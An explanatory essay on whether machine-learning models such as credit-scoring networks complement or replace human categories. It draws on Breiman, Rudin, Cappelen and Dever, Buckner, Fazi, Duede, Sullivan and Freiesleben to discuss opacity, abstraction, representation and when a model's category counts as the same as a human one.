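# Whether algorithmic models complement or replace human categories, and what that means for explaining machine decisions

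## How algorithmic models classify, and why their decisions are opaque

An algorithmic model is a computer model fitted to past cases to predict an output from a set of inputs. Some score loan applicants for banks, while others classify skin lesions as cancerous or harmless, or emails as spam or not. These models assign cases to categories that people already used, such as "creditworthy" or "malignant". But the distinctions inside a model come from data, and a loan officer or doctor might not draw the same ones. These distinctions may complement human categories, by applying, refining or adding to them, or may replace them, by taking over their role in a decision. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about which happens and how to explain the resulting decisions.

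### Two cultures of modelling

The term "algorithmic model" comes from the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that takes in inputs x and produces responses y. One culture of statisticians fills the box with a data model, an explicit assumption about how the data arose. Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The other culture, which uses algorithmic models, leaves the inside of the box unknown and looks for any function that predicts y well on cases held back from the fitting. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought their commitment to data models had kept them from working on the most interesting problems.

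Breiman acknowledged a conflict between accuracy and readability, which he called the Occam dilemma: accurate prediction generally requires complex models, and simple, readable ones are not the most accurate. He gave decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for readability and a B for prediction. Random forests, his preferred method, combine the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with some randomness. He gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for readability. On one data set of letters, a forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%, but on diabetes records it cut the rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%. He advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand the predictor.

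Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac gave an early counterexample in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. He had built a scorecard, which adds up points for facts about a borrower. It used 27 characteristics and slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, and that in credit rating accuracy has priority while readability "can be finessed".

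Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley and calls his result the norm. Her argument starts from the Rashomon effect, Breiman's observation that many quite different models often predict the same data about equally well. When outcomes are noisy, so that two borrowers with identical records can fare differently, no model is close to perfect and many perform about as well as the best. If there are enough of these models, and if simple functions can approximate the complex ones, some of them will be simple. The argument doesn't apply where the input determines the answer, as with whether a photograph contains a chair. Rudin grants that enormously complex neural networks dominate there and in language. Loan decisions are among the noisy problems, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she wrote with nine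 colleagues.

Recent studies of loans seem to disagree about whether complex models predict better than simple ones, partly because they compared different models. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that forests and similar ensembles consistently beat both logistic regression and single trees. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) report scores on a Taiwanese benchmark of about 0.775 for an ensemble of trees and about 0.719 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every defaulter is ranked above every payer. But *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) found that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, classified 71.5% of loans correctly,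 no better than a readable rule that compares the credit score with a cut-off that depends on the loan amount. However, the transformer received only the credit score and the loan amount, which leave little for a complex model to learn.

The Taiwanese gap does not refute Rudin either. She considers plain logistic regression too simple for most problems, and her claim is about somewhat richer models that still fit on a sheet of paper. The gap measures what lenders lose by staying with logistic regression, which Kanziga and colleagues describe as still the standard in regulated retail lending. A lender with noisy data, then, may well not need an opaque model. Many models in use are still opaque, and neural networks are the hardest case.

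### One loan application, followed through a network

The arithmetic of a very small network is easy to do by hand. An invented loan applicant earns 40,000 a year, owes 60% of that, and missed a fifth of the past year's payments. The lender turns these facts into numbers of similar size, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. An ordered list of numbers like this is called a vector.

The first layer has two "neurons", A and B. Each is a formula that multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. With weights of −1, 2 and 1, neuron A yields −0.4 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. With weights of 2, −1 and 1, neuron B yields 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.4. The vector (1.0, 0.4) now represents the applicant. The output neuron subtracts half of B's value and a constant of 1.6 from A's value, which gives −0.8. A final function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0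 and 1, and turns −0.8 into 0.31. The lender reads this as a 31% chance of default and refuses the applicant because its limit is 25%.

Neuron B's value rises with income and missed payments and falls with debt. With only three inputs, a loan officer might still summarize it as "earns well, owes little, pays late anyway". But in a deep network, which has several layers between input and output, each layer recombines numbers that earlier layers have already recombined. Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, describes each layer's output as a new representation, which then serves as the input to a deeper one.

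A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It runs old applications through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the weights stop changing much, and their final values determine what A and B respond to.

People chose nearly everything else, including the label, which is what the model predicts. In an example of Hoadley's, a good customer is one with no severe delinquency over the next six months, and a different period or definition of "severe" would make a different category. People also chose which old cases to train on, which facts to record about each, how large to make the network, and where to set the cut-off. As *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes, the model estimates a probability, and a cut-off on that probability creates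 the two classes. At a cut-off of 35%, the same applicant, with the same estimate of 0.31, gets the loan. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* points out that an unforeseen default costs the lender vastly more than a wrongly predicted one. This gives the lender a financial reason to set the cut-off low, but no new information about the applicant. A lender can have a program search for the best cut-off, but someone still has to define "best".

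### Lucie's mortgage

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an invented case with a neural network of more realistic size. Lucie applies for a mortgage on her bank's website, enters her financial history and gives access to her social media accounts. The bank declines within minutes. A neural network named SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550 on a scale from 1 to 1000, which the bank considers very poor. No human took a direct part in the decision.

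Lucie wants to know what the 550 means, what makes it mean that, and which considerations led to it. The bank, which is unusually forthcoming, shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, and the input, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, one of which is her count of Twitter followers. It also explains that the programmers had millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and that training adjusted the weights until the network's outputs came close to those scores. The labels in this story are therefore the assessors' opinions about creditworthiness, not records of who repaid. If the assessors shared a prejudice, training would have favored weights that reproduced it.

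Finally the bank lets Lucie watch the network calculate her score. She points to a neuron in the middle whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank answers that the number by itself has nothing to do with her, since only the network as a whole produces an assessment. She then asks whether the score came from her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can find all three in the list of inputs, but it can't tell her how any of them affected the score.

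### Why disclosure leaves some opacity in place

A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps from input to output. The information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and Fazi restates them. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds the algorithm, often to protect a trade secret. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises mathematically over a very large number of dimensions, and the scale and style in which people reason and find meaning.

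Lucie's bank has dealt with secrecy by opening its files, and a patient engineer could make up for the skill she lacks. But the engineer could check every multiplication and still be unable to tell her what 13,483 has to do with her mortgage. The code and weights fully determine what the network computes, but Lucie wants to know how the computation divides into considerations that a person could weigh. She can't learn that from more of the same numbers, so the mismatch remains even after full disclosure. Programmers are in much the same position. Fazi notes that deep networks are often illegible even to the people who set them up, and she regards this kind of opacity as the most conceptually challenging.

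Scale and style are separate obstacles to understanding a model, and scale alone can make a model hard to understand even if it isn't a neural network. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) fitted a loan-default model that consists of one formula, a product of 42 features, each raised to its own power. The whole formula is visible, and features such as "total interest received" have ordinary meanings, but hardly anyone could take it in. They shortened it to a rule over seven features. Across four financial data sets, dropping the weak features barely reduced predictive performance, although some of the simpler rules no longer reproduced the original model's behaviour faithfully.

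Shortening helps less with a difference in style. If a number in the middle of a network responds to a mixture that no human word describes, Lucie would find that one number as puzzling as a thousand of them. How often networks contain such mixtures is an empirical question. Looking at the weights is also not the only possible way to understand a network. Cappelen and Dever are cautiously hopeful because the human skull also contains an immensely complex network, yet people manage to say what others mean.

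### Interpreting, explaining, justifying, understanding

Someone who asks for "an explanation" of a model may want any of four things. Interpreting a model means describing what it computes across all cases, in terms a person can use. Explaining an output means identifying what produced one particular result, such as Lucie's 550. Justifying a decision means giving reasons why acting on that result was right, or at least acceptable. Understanding the world through a model means using it to learn about the thing modelled, for instance why borrowers default.

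A model can be perfectly readable and still teach its users little about causes. Rudin's example is predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. Past crimes are good predictors, and users can see how a short formula uses them, but in her view they do not cause later crimes.

An opaque model can sometimes give better information about the data than a readable one. Breiman reanalysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, for whom predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, and its weights indicated that two variables were important. When he ran it on those two alone, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, which is too complex to read, had an error rate of 12.3% and identified two other variables, either of which gave 14.3% by itself. The forest's results showed which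 variables predict death, but because these two were highly correlated, the results could not show which of them, if either, mattered medically.

The same model's predictions can be easy to explain for one person and hard to explain for another. Kanziga and colleagues combined a readable logistic scorecard with an opaque correction and calculated how much of each prediction came from the scorecard. They tested this on survey data from four East African countries, predicting who has a bank account. The share of predictions in the least readable group was 18 percentage points higher among rural respondents than among urban ones.

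Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. Suppose following fans of French film had pulled Lucie's score down. That would explain the 550 but would be a poor reason to deny her a house. Conversely, the bank might defend its reliance on SmartCredit by pointing to a long record of sound scores, and still have no idea what produced hers. Cappelen and Dever give Lucie two motives for asking. She wants to know what to change before she applies again, and she wants to be able to see that her treatment wasn't capricious. A correct explanation may be enough for the practical motive, but the moral one seems to require a justification as well.

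When a bank acts on a score like Lucie's, do the distinctions the model has learned complement the human category of creditworthiness or replace it? If those distinctions do not match any of Lucie's own, what can the bank truthfully tell her about its decision, and how much of an explanation does it owe her?

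## In what sense a model is an abstraction

The small network that rejected the invented loan applicant turned three facts about that person into two numbers, 1.0 and 0.4. A second applicant, who earns 50,000 a year, owes 70% of that amount and missed a tenth of the past year's payments, would produce the same two numbers and therefore the same 31% chance of default. After its first layer, the network cannot distinguish the two applicants. A loan officer who classes them both as "risky" also loses the difference between them. Philosophers call this omission of detail abstraction. Whether the network and the officer can do each other's work depends partly on whether the word means the same thing for both.

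### Leaving things out and making things up

Godfrey-Smith argues in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (2006) that a description can depart from its subject in two ways. An abstract description leaves a lot out but is still literally true, while an idealized one gives the subject features that it clearly doesn't have, to keep things simple. For example, "Borrowers who miss payments default more often" is abstract. "Borrowers know exactly what they will earn next year" is an idealization if an economist knows it is false but assumes it to simplify a calculation, and a mistake if she believes it. Sánchez-Dorado, in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (2025), finds much the same distinction in the work of Nancy Cartwright, Martin Jones, Arnon Levy and other philosophers of science.

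A single model usually involves both abstraction and idealization. The simplest models of evolution track how common the variants of one gene are in a population. Ignoring the other genes is an abstraction. But biologists who use these models also idealize the population by treating it as infinite and free of mutation. Godfrey-Smith adds that mathematics makes it difficult to leave something out without also assuming it is absent. For example, a physicist who wants to leave out friction normally has to write an equation for a world without friction.

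Sánchez-Dorado adds that the parts of a system depend on each other, so removing some often distorts the rest. She cites Collin Rice's example of a model that omits the environment and so misstates how genes contribute to development. A credit model without local unemployment figures could similarly misattribute the effect of unemployment to whichever recorded facts vary with it. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on what people use the model for.

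The distinction still helps clarify Breiman's two cultures. A statistician who uses logistic regression to explain how defaults arise claims that the facts about a borrower combine as a weighted sum. Few people think they do, so the explanation is an idealization. Someone who fits a random forest and claims only that it predicts well leaves out nearly everything about borrowers, but claims nothing about them that is known to be false.

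Levy treats abstraction as a matter of degree. As Stuart and Kozlov report in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2024), he counts one representation as more abstract than another if it is less informative about the same target, so "mammal" is more abstract than "red-tailed chipmunk". "Mammal" also covers more animals, which makes it easy to confuse abstraction with generality, the range of cases that a description fits. But a description can be abstract without being general. For example, "the bank's largest debtor" conveys very little about a person, yet it fits only one. Machine-learning researchers use "generalization" differently, to mean that a model predicts well on cases not used in its training.

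Compression is different too. A zip file is shorter than the original and leaves nothing out, so it compresses without abstracting. Once a compression method does discard something, someone has to settle what to discard. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, mentions one way to settle it that researchers have applied to deep networks, the information bottleneck. It replaces an input X, such as a loan application, with a more compact representation T that still helps to predict an outcome Y, such as default. The best T makes the following quantity as small as possible:

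$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

Here I measures how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the weight given to predictive information. The first term penalises detail about the application, and the second rewards detail that helps predict default. If Y changes from default to fraud, different details become worth keeping.

### Levels of abstraction

The philosopher Luciano Floridi turned this dependence on a purpose into a method, which he adapted from computer science. A level of abstraction, in his sense, is a chosen set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated meaning and range of values, such as "payments missed in the past year, from 0 to 12". A lender might describe Lucie by her income, debts and missed payments, while a doctor would choose her age, blood pressure and medical history. Neither set captures Lucie as she really is, and we can't say which is correct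 until somebody names a purpose. The purpose limits which observables make sense, and blood pressure is a poor one for most lending decisions. Once a lender has fixed the observables, statements about Lucie's missed payments are true or false.

A neural network is an odd case under this definition because its input and output variables, such as income and the probability of default, have stated meanings, while the variables in between have only values. The 13,483 that puzzled Lucie is the value of one of these variables, which isn't yet an observable because nobody has been able to specify what it measures. People chose the levels of abstraction for the inputs and outputs, but the variables that connect them may not form a level at all.

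### Locke's triangle and Berkeley's objection

The dispute about what an abstraction could be goes back to a passage on triangles in John Locke's *Essay* of 1690. Locke held that the mind starts with ideas of particular things and slowly forms general ones from them. But the general idea of a triangle has to cover kinds that exclude one another, such as equilateral and scalene, and Locke wrote that it must be "all and none of these at once".

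George Berkeley ridiculed this in 1710. He argued that anyone who looks for such an idea in their own mind will find only particular triangles, each with definite sides and angles. He also found it hard to believe that two children can't chatter about their sugar-plums and rattles until they have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". Berkeley and later David Hume held that people reason about triangles in general by letting one particular triangle stand for the rest. A proof about that triangle applies to all triangles if it relies on the triangle having three sides and not on its size or particular angles.

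*Empiricism without Magic*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, argues that both accounts leave something unexplained. Locke never specified how the mind knows what to leave out, and Berkeley and Hume never specified how it picks a suitable example or keeps to that example's relevant features. Hume admitted this and attributed the choice to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

Godfrey-Smith gives a modern warning that resembles Berkeley's complaint. He warns against reifying abstractions, which means treating the product of an abstraction as an additional thing in the world. His examples include statistics that scientists come to treat as causes in their own right. A banker could easily make the same error with Lucie's credit score of 550, which summarises a calculation over her records, by speaking of it as a quantity of creditworthiness inside her that the network has detected.

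### Transformational abstraction

Buckner thinks that deep convolutional networks, a kind of neural network widely used for images, show how a mind could do what Locke described. Everyday categories are difficult because of what engineers call nuisance variation. A cat seen from the front may share fewer pixel values with the same cat seen from behind than with a dog seen from the front. Differences in size, position and rotation cause this problem for almost every category, so a general method for handling them would help with chairs as much as with cats.

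A convolutional network handles position in two steps, which a row of five pixels can illustrate. Let 0 be dark and 1 bright, and let the row be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first step, convolution, slides a small filter along the row and does the same calculation at every position. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to bright. As in the loan network, the program then replaces any negative result with zero, so this filter responds only to edges that run from dark to bright.

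The second step is pooling. In its most common form, max-pooling, the program keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Taking the four results in pairs leaves 1, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the filter gives 1, 0, 0, 0, and pooling again leaves 1, 0. The next layer receives a signal that there is an edge in the left half, but not exactly where. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0, 1, so one round of pooling cancels out only small shifts. Pooling across several filters, each tuned to edges at a different angle, cancels out some rotation in the same way.

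Deep networks repeat these steps many times. Later filters work on the pooled results of earlier ones, so they can respond to angles made of lines and then to figures made of angles, tolerating more variation in position and pose at each stage. Buckner describes the outcome geometrically, treating each image as a point in a many-dimensional space where distance measures dissimilarity. In the space of raw pixels, the regions for different categories are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, a comparison he takes from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues. Each layer unfolds the sheets a little more, until a simple boundary can separate triangles from squares. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction.

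He replies to Berkeley that the general idea of a triangle is a region of this transformed space. Equilateral and scalene triangles are both points in the region. The region can cover all of them without contradiction because it is not itself a triangle or a picture of one.

Buckner agrees with Berkeley that nobody can form a mental image with inconsistent features, and he describes the regions as lying below the level of anything a person could notice by introspection. His argument therefore depends on the premise that something a person can't introspect can serve as a general idea. This premise is plausible for sorting triangles from squares but less so for proving theorems, because Berkeley and Hume were explaining how people reason, and a proof takes more than recognising the figure. Buckner answers that the transformations can be run backwards, from a point in the region to a particular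 example, which would supply the representative triangles that Berkeley's account requires. Networks can already generate images of new and plausible chairs in this way. But he leaves open whether convolution and pooling alone could ever extract a mathematical property such as number.

A study cited by Buckner also complicates the definition of abstraction as omission. Although pooling discards information, the study found that details such as position and pose were most accessible in the deepest layers of a trained network. The network seems to have separated these details from the object's category rather than deleted them. Buckner's own definition allows for this. One format is more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation in those tasks. Like Floridi's levels, this definition makes abstraction relative to a purpose.

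### The chair test

Triangles are too easy a test of the theory, since even three-layer networks can classify them. Chairs are harder because they have no defining shape, and in 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. Chair later proved the hardest of the 20 categories in a standard contest for labelling photographs, whose 2012 edition supplied 11,530 images for training and validation. Several convolutional networks of the 2010s still reached accuracies between 50% and 70% on chairs without being given a definition of one.

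Results like these support Buckner's claim that a network can acquire a category from examples by using general-purpose operations. They are weaker evidence that it does so the way people do. Engineers can add noise that is almost invisible to people to a photograph and cause a network to assign it confidently to the wrong category. Networks with a different design and different training data often misclassify the same altered image. So the variations that change a network's classification differ somewhat from those that change a person's. Buckner accepts this and falls back on the less specific claim that networks and the mammalian visual cortex share a general type of mechanism, which alternates steps that detect features with steps that add tolerance to variation, even if they classify particular images differently.

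### Abstraction as construction

Fazi argues that deep learning does not continue the older kind of abstraction found in data models. A data model describes Breiman's black box of nature by replacing it with something simpler that people can read. An algorithmic model, in her words, "constructs and stands as another black box", and does not describe what connects inputs to outputs.

Fazi's example is a handwritten zero. A person might notice that it resembles an upright oval. A network finds patterns among the light and dark values in a grid of pixels, and Fazi argues that people would not, and could not, have abstracted the features it finds. She sees even more independence in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. Neither its moves nor the games it trained on came from people. She uses such cases to argue that human and machine abstractions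 are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure.

Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, argue that machine learning lacks interpretation. It provides what they call naked predictions, numbers that come with no view about what exists or how it works. They imagine Newton applying a learning algorithm to astronomical data. He would get accurate predictions and perhaps hundreds of pages of numerical relationships, but would not find the inverse square law in them.

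Fazi's argument depends on the premise that abstraction, in its older role, yields a simpler description of whatever produced the data. Buckner's depends on the premise that tolerance for irrelevant variation is enough for abstraction, whether or not anyone can read the result. Buckner compares a network's late layers with the input image, while Fazi compares the whole network with the process it models. To that extent both can be right, because a network can strip out the position and pose of a chair in every photograph and still contain no readable account of what makes something a chair. They do conflict over whether people could have formed the same features, since Buckner expects broad similarities with the visual cortex and Fazi denies any common ground. Neither definition of abstraction can settle that dispute, which needs evidence about particular networks.

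Fazi's contrast between description and construction is also less sharp than she makes it. Sánchez-Dorado's main case is Marie Tharp, who mapped the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s from scattered lines of depth soundings. Tharp omitted the water, but she also drew shadows as if the sun shone on the seabed, exaggerated heights by a factor of 40, and filled the gaps between soundings with educated guesses. The pattern she imposed on the data showed a rift valley running along a mountain chain, and it helped persuade geologists that continents move. Her map was both a construction and a description of a real ridge. It differs from SmartCredit, which is also a construction, in that other geologists could read the map, see what it implied about the seabed and argue with it.

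### Representing a target without representing its parts

An algorithmic model may represent something even if it isn't a readable description. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates two easily confused meanings of "representation". Engineers call the activity in a layer a representation because of its function inside the network. Philosophers of science usually mean that a model corresponds in some respect to a target outside it. Duede argues that deep models represent in this second sense, because their inputs and outputs stand for features of a target, such as a person's height in centimetres. It remains uncertain whether the units and weights in between also stand for anything.

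Duede places models on a scale by how closely they match their targets. Near one end is a simple linear regression, in which nearly every term corresponds to some aspect of the target. Near the other end is the lattice gas, a simulation of flowing liquids in which everything happens at points on a flat grid and time advances in steps. It reproduces the large-scale patterns of a flow, but someone who took the grid for the structure of water would draw false conclusions. Duede thinks scientists are justified in placing deep models near this end, among highly idealized models.

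Some scientists who look inside their networks take the opposite view. One group trained a network to predict how much energy a compound absorbs or releases as it forms from its elements. They saw elements cluster in the first layer according to their places in the periodic table, and they related the later layers to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they needed to show that the layers represent chemical facts at all, but only assumed it.

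He makes the same objection to Buckner's hierarchy of lines, angles and shapes. Each layer is a mathematical function of the one before it, so at most it represents that layer. Information about the original may survive, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard still carries information about the orchard. But nothing guarantees this, so composing functions is not the same as composing meanings. He cites the images with added noise as evidence that such information isn't reliably stable as it passes through a network.

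This objection weakens Buckner's account without refuting it. Duede concludes that nobody has good general grounds for reading a network part by part, but he doesn't claim to have shown that the parts stand for nothing. Better evidence about a particular network could supply those grounds. For instance, experimenters could change its internal values and check whether the output changes as a simpler, readable model predicts. Duede's label is also slightly misleading. A hidden unit that corresponds to nothing in a borrower implies nothing false about borrowers unless somebody assigns it a meaning it doesn't have. The network's interior then simply doesn't describe its target, which by Godfrey-Smith's definitions is closer to extreme abstraction than to idealization.

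### Opacity and weak links

Scientists often want a model to help them understand the world. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to this is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is about, rather than opacity. Duede's argument, by contrast, may suggest that opaque models are useless for understanding the world.

She begins with an easily understood model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin is content if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square, and the moves continue until every coin is content. The board ends up segregated, although no coin requires a majority of its own kind. Schelling had shown how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, but not that it actually arises that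 way. Knowing more about the coins or the order of the moves would not have settled that question. Years later, studies of real residents' preferences gave limited support to his explanation.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she regards as equally opaque. The first identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to whether it is cancerous, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

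The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients and predicts 78 medical conditions. It improved predictive accuracy by 15% but did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test doesn't distinguish patients. That suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases. According to Sullivan, Deep Patient shows that prediction from records is possible and provides hypotheses for clinical research, but can't yet explain why patients fall ill.

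The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given several photographs of each person in a pair, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified the gay person in 91% of pairs of men and 83% of pairs of women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other research counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network, despite its accuracy, provides no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

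The comparison is good evidence that links matter, because understanding varies while opacity stays the same. It doesn't show that opacity is harmless, which would require holding the link constant and varying the opacity. The analogy with Schelling is also imperfect. He knew which mechanism his model contained, so later researchers knew what to look for in real cities. Deep Patient's developers can't list the patterns their network relies on, which makes it harder to gather the evidence that would strengthen the link.

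Sullivan accepts that a model would give little understanding if nobody knew anything about it beyond its inputs and outputs. But she thinks developers can usually learn enough from indirect methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. These can reveal, for example, that a network tells wolves from dogs by snow in the background. Duede trusts such maps much less, because a bright patch over an eagle's beak doesn't establish that the network uses beaks as such, and inactive units may matter as much as active ones. If he is right, opacity makes link uncertainty harder to reduce, so the two are not independent.

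Sullivan also grants that opacity can prevent people from understanding the model itself. A bank with excellent evidence about why borrowers default still couldn't tell Lucie how the facts in its files produced her 550.

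## When a model's category counts as the same as a human one

SmartCredit, the invented network that gave Lucie her score of 550, learned from scores that human assessors had given to earlier borrowers. The bank used to call people "high risk" when an assessor scored them low, and now it does so when the network scores them low. If both uses of the phrase pick out the same category, the network applies a category that people already had. If not, the bank now sorts its customers by a new category under the old name. There are three plausible tests of whether the categories are the same, and a model can pass one and fail another. The first is whether the model and people sort cases the same way, the second is whether their categories play the same role in further reasoning, and the third is whether the categories refer to the same thing.

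### Sorting the same cases the same way

Suppose a loan officer and a model each review the files of 100 applicants and flag the high risks. Both flag the same 45 people, and both pass another 45. Each also flags five people the other passes, so they agree on 90 of the 100 applicants.

The officer and the model each flagged half of the 100 files. If both had flagged at random, they would have agreed on about 50, so 90% agreement is impressive. It would be much less impressive in a safer pool of 100 where both flag the same two people, both pass 88, and each flags five whom the other passes. Agreement is still 90%, but random flagging at that rate would produce about 87%, and the officer and the model share only two of the 12 people whom either considers risky.

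Even in the original pool, 90% agreement does little to explain why they disagree about the other ten people. Two officers who mean the same thing by "high risk" will still disagree about some files because one is stricter or overlooks a page, so imperfect agreement doesn't show that the categories differ. But if the five people flagged only by the model are all self-employed, the model may be sorting partly by employment, even though the agreement is still 90%.

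Even if a model's category agreed perfectly with a human one, the two could still be different categories. Among vertebrates, the species with hearts are the same as the species with kidneys, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. Sorting the objects by "basketball" and sorting them by "orange" give identical results until a pumpkin or a blue basketball appears. Cappelen and Dever add that two networks trained on the same data can treat new cases slightly differently, because training involves chance. The properties the two networks respond to could be radically different and still have coincided on nearly every case so far.

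If a model and people classify cases the same way, that is evidence that they share a category, and the evidence gets stronger as the cases become more varied. Researchers have measured this agreement for many networks, but it isn't what makes two categories the same.

### Playing the same role

A loan officer who classifies an applicant as "high risk" may then ask for a guarantor, offer a smaller loan, or expect trouble if interest rates rise. These uses are part of her concept of high risk, because a concept is the capacity to pick out a category and use it in further judgments.

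Freiesleben gives concepts two roles. In their abstractional role, they apply to some things and not others, as "metro" applies to the systems in both Munich and London. In their functional role, they let whoever has them do something. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult problems she has never seen. This ability comes in degrees, since she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. "Smartphone" is recent, and people 100,000 years ago probably had hunting concepts that nobody understands now.

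The two roles give him two conditions for saying that a part U of a model represents a learned concept C:

- Coactivation: U becomes active when the model receives instances of C.
- Functional role: removing or altering U takes away or changes the work that C does in the prediction.

The part of a model that represents a category can be a variable, a parameter or a combination of them. In Newton's law of gravity, the variable m represents mass, because raising m raises the predicted pull.

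In the small loan network described earlier, neuron A's value rises with debt and missed payments and falls with income, so someone might guess that it represents being financially overstretched. An engineer could check coactivation by running files through the network and seeing whether A is high for the applicants whom officers consider overstretched and low for the rest. She could check the functional role by setting A to zero. For the rejected applicant, the output neuron's total then falls from −0.8 to −1.8 and the estimated chance of default from 31% to 14%, which is under the lender's limit of 25%. Nothing changes for applicants whose A was already zero. This is roughly what should happen if A represents being overstretched, although the engineer would need to test many more applicants to rule out a different reading. She also has to decide which applicants count as overstretched,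 so this test also faces the problem of the orange basketballs.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. A network that separates sweaters from shoes might use shape, a cue such as laces, a texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, or a background color peculiar to the training pictures. He finds evidence that networks use features of all these kinds, and speculates that most concepts useful for prediction alone are ones people don't use. He rejects the popular idea that a network stores each human concept in a single unit. Units that researchers have matched to a concept often respond to it only weakly, and removing them usually does little damage. The concept may instead be spread across many units.

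Changing the conditions can reveal that a model's category and a human one play different roles, even if they match in ordinary cases. Freiesleben cites a study of loan data in which buying a bird could make an applicant eligible for a loan. People with more pets may repay more often, but acquiring a pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy. A model that relies on pet ownership could approve exactly the same people as a loan officer until an applicant buys a pet.

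The philosopher Florian Boge uses the term "functional concept proxies" for representations that support the same inferences as a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its connections to other concepts. SmartCredit's "high risk" feeds into a cut-off, while an officer's concept of high risk connects to money, contracts and losing one's job. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether a system that outputs credit scores must also grasp what borrowing is. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural mind, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to having a concept.

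Under a strict test of role, though, two people would also have different categories whenever they drew different inferences. In an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. No doctor would draw that conclusion, because arthritis affects only joints. Yet the doctor can correct him only if they are both talking about arthritis. One remedy is to require a shared role only in the inferences that matter for a given purpose. SmartCredit and the officer might then have the same category for setting interest rates and different ones for advising a borrower.

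### Referring to the same thing

Burge concluded instead that what the patient's word is about depends partly on factors outside his head. According to this view, called externalism, those factors include history, community and surroundings. The philosopher Saul Kripke developed a version of it for names. For example, parents name a baby Richard Feynman and tell friends about him, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who hears the name can refer to Feynman even if they know only that he is a famous physicist, or are badly mistaken about him.

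Cappelen and Dever think externalism is the right approach to AI outputs. They compare looking for meaning inside a network to looking for a banknote's value in its threads. The value depends on what people do with the note, so even the closest examination of the paper won't reveal it. Similarly, SmartCredit's "high risk" could mean the same thing as the officer's even though their inner workings are entirely different, just as two people with different brains can both talk about Paris.

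Kripke's account doesn't fit SmartCredit as it stands, because the network never points at anything and doesn't intend to use a word as its teachers did. Cappelen and Dever respond with "anthropocentric abstraction", which means taking a theory developed for people and removing whatever merely reflects the kind of animal people are. It is hard to know how much to remove, because a theory reduced to "meaning depends on some relation to the outside world" would fit almost anything.

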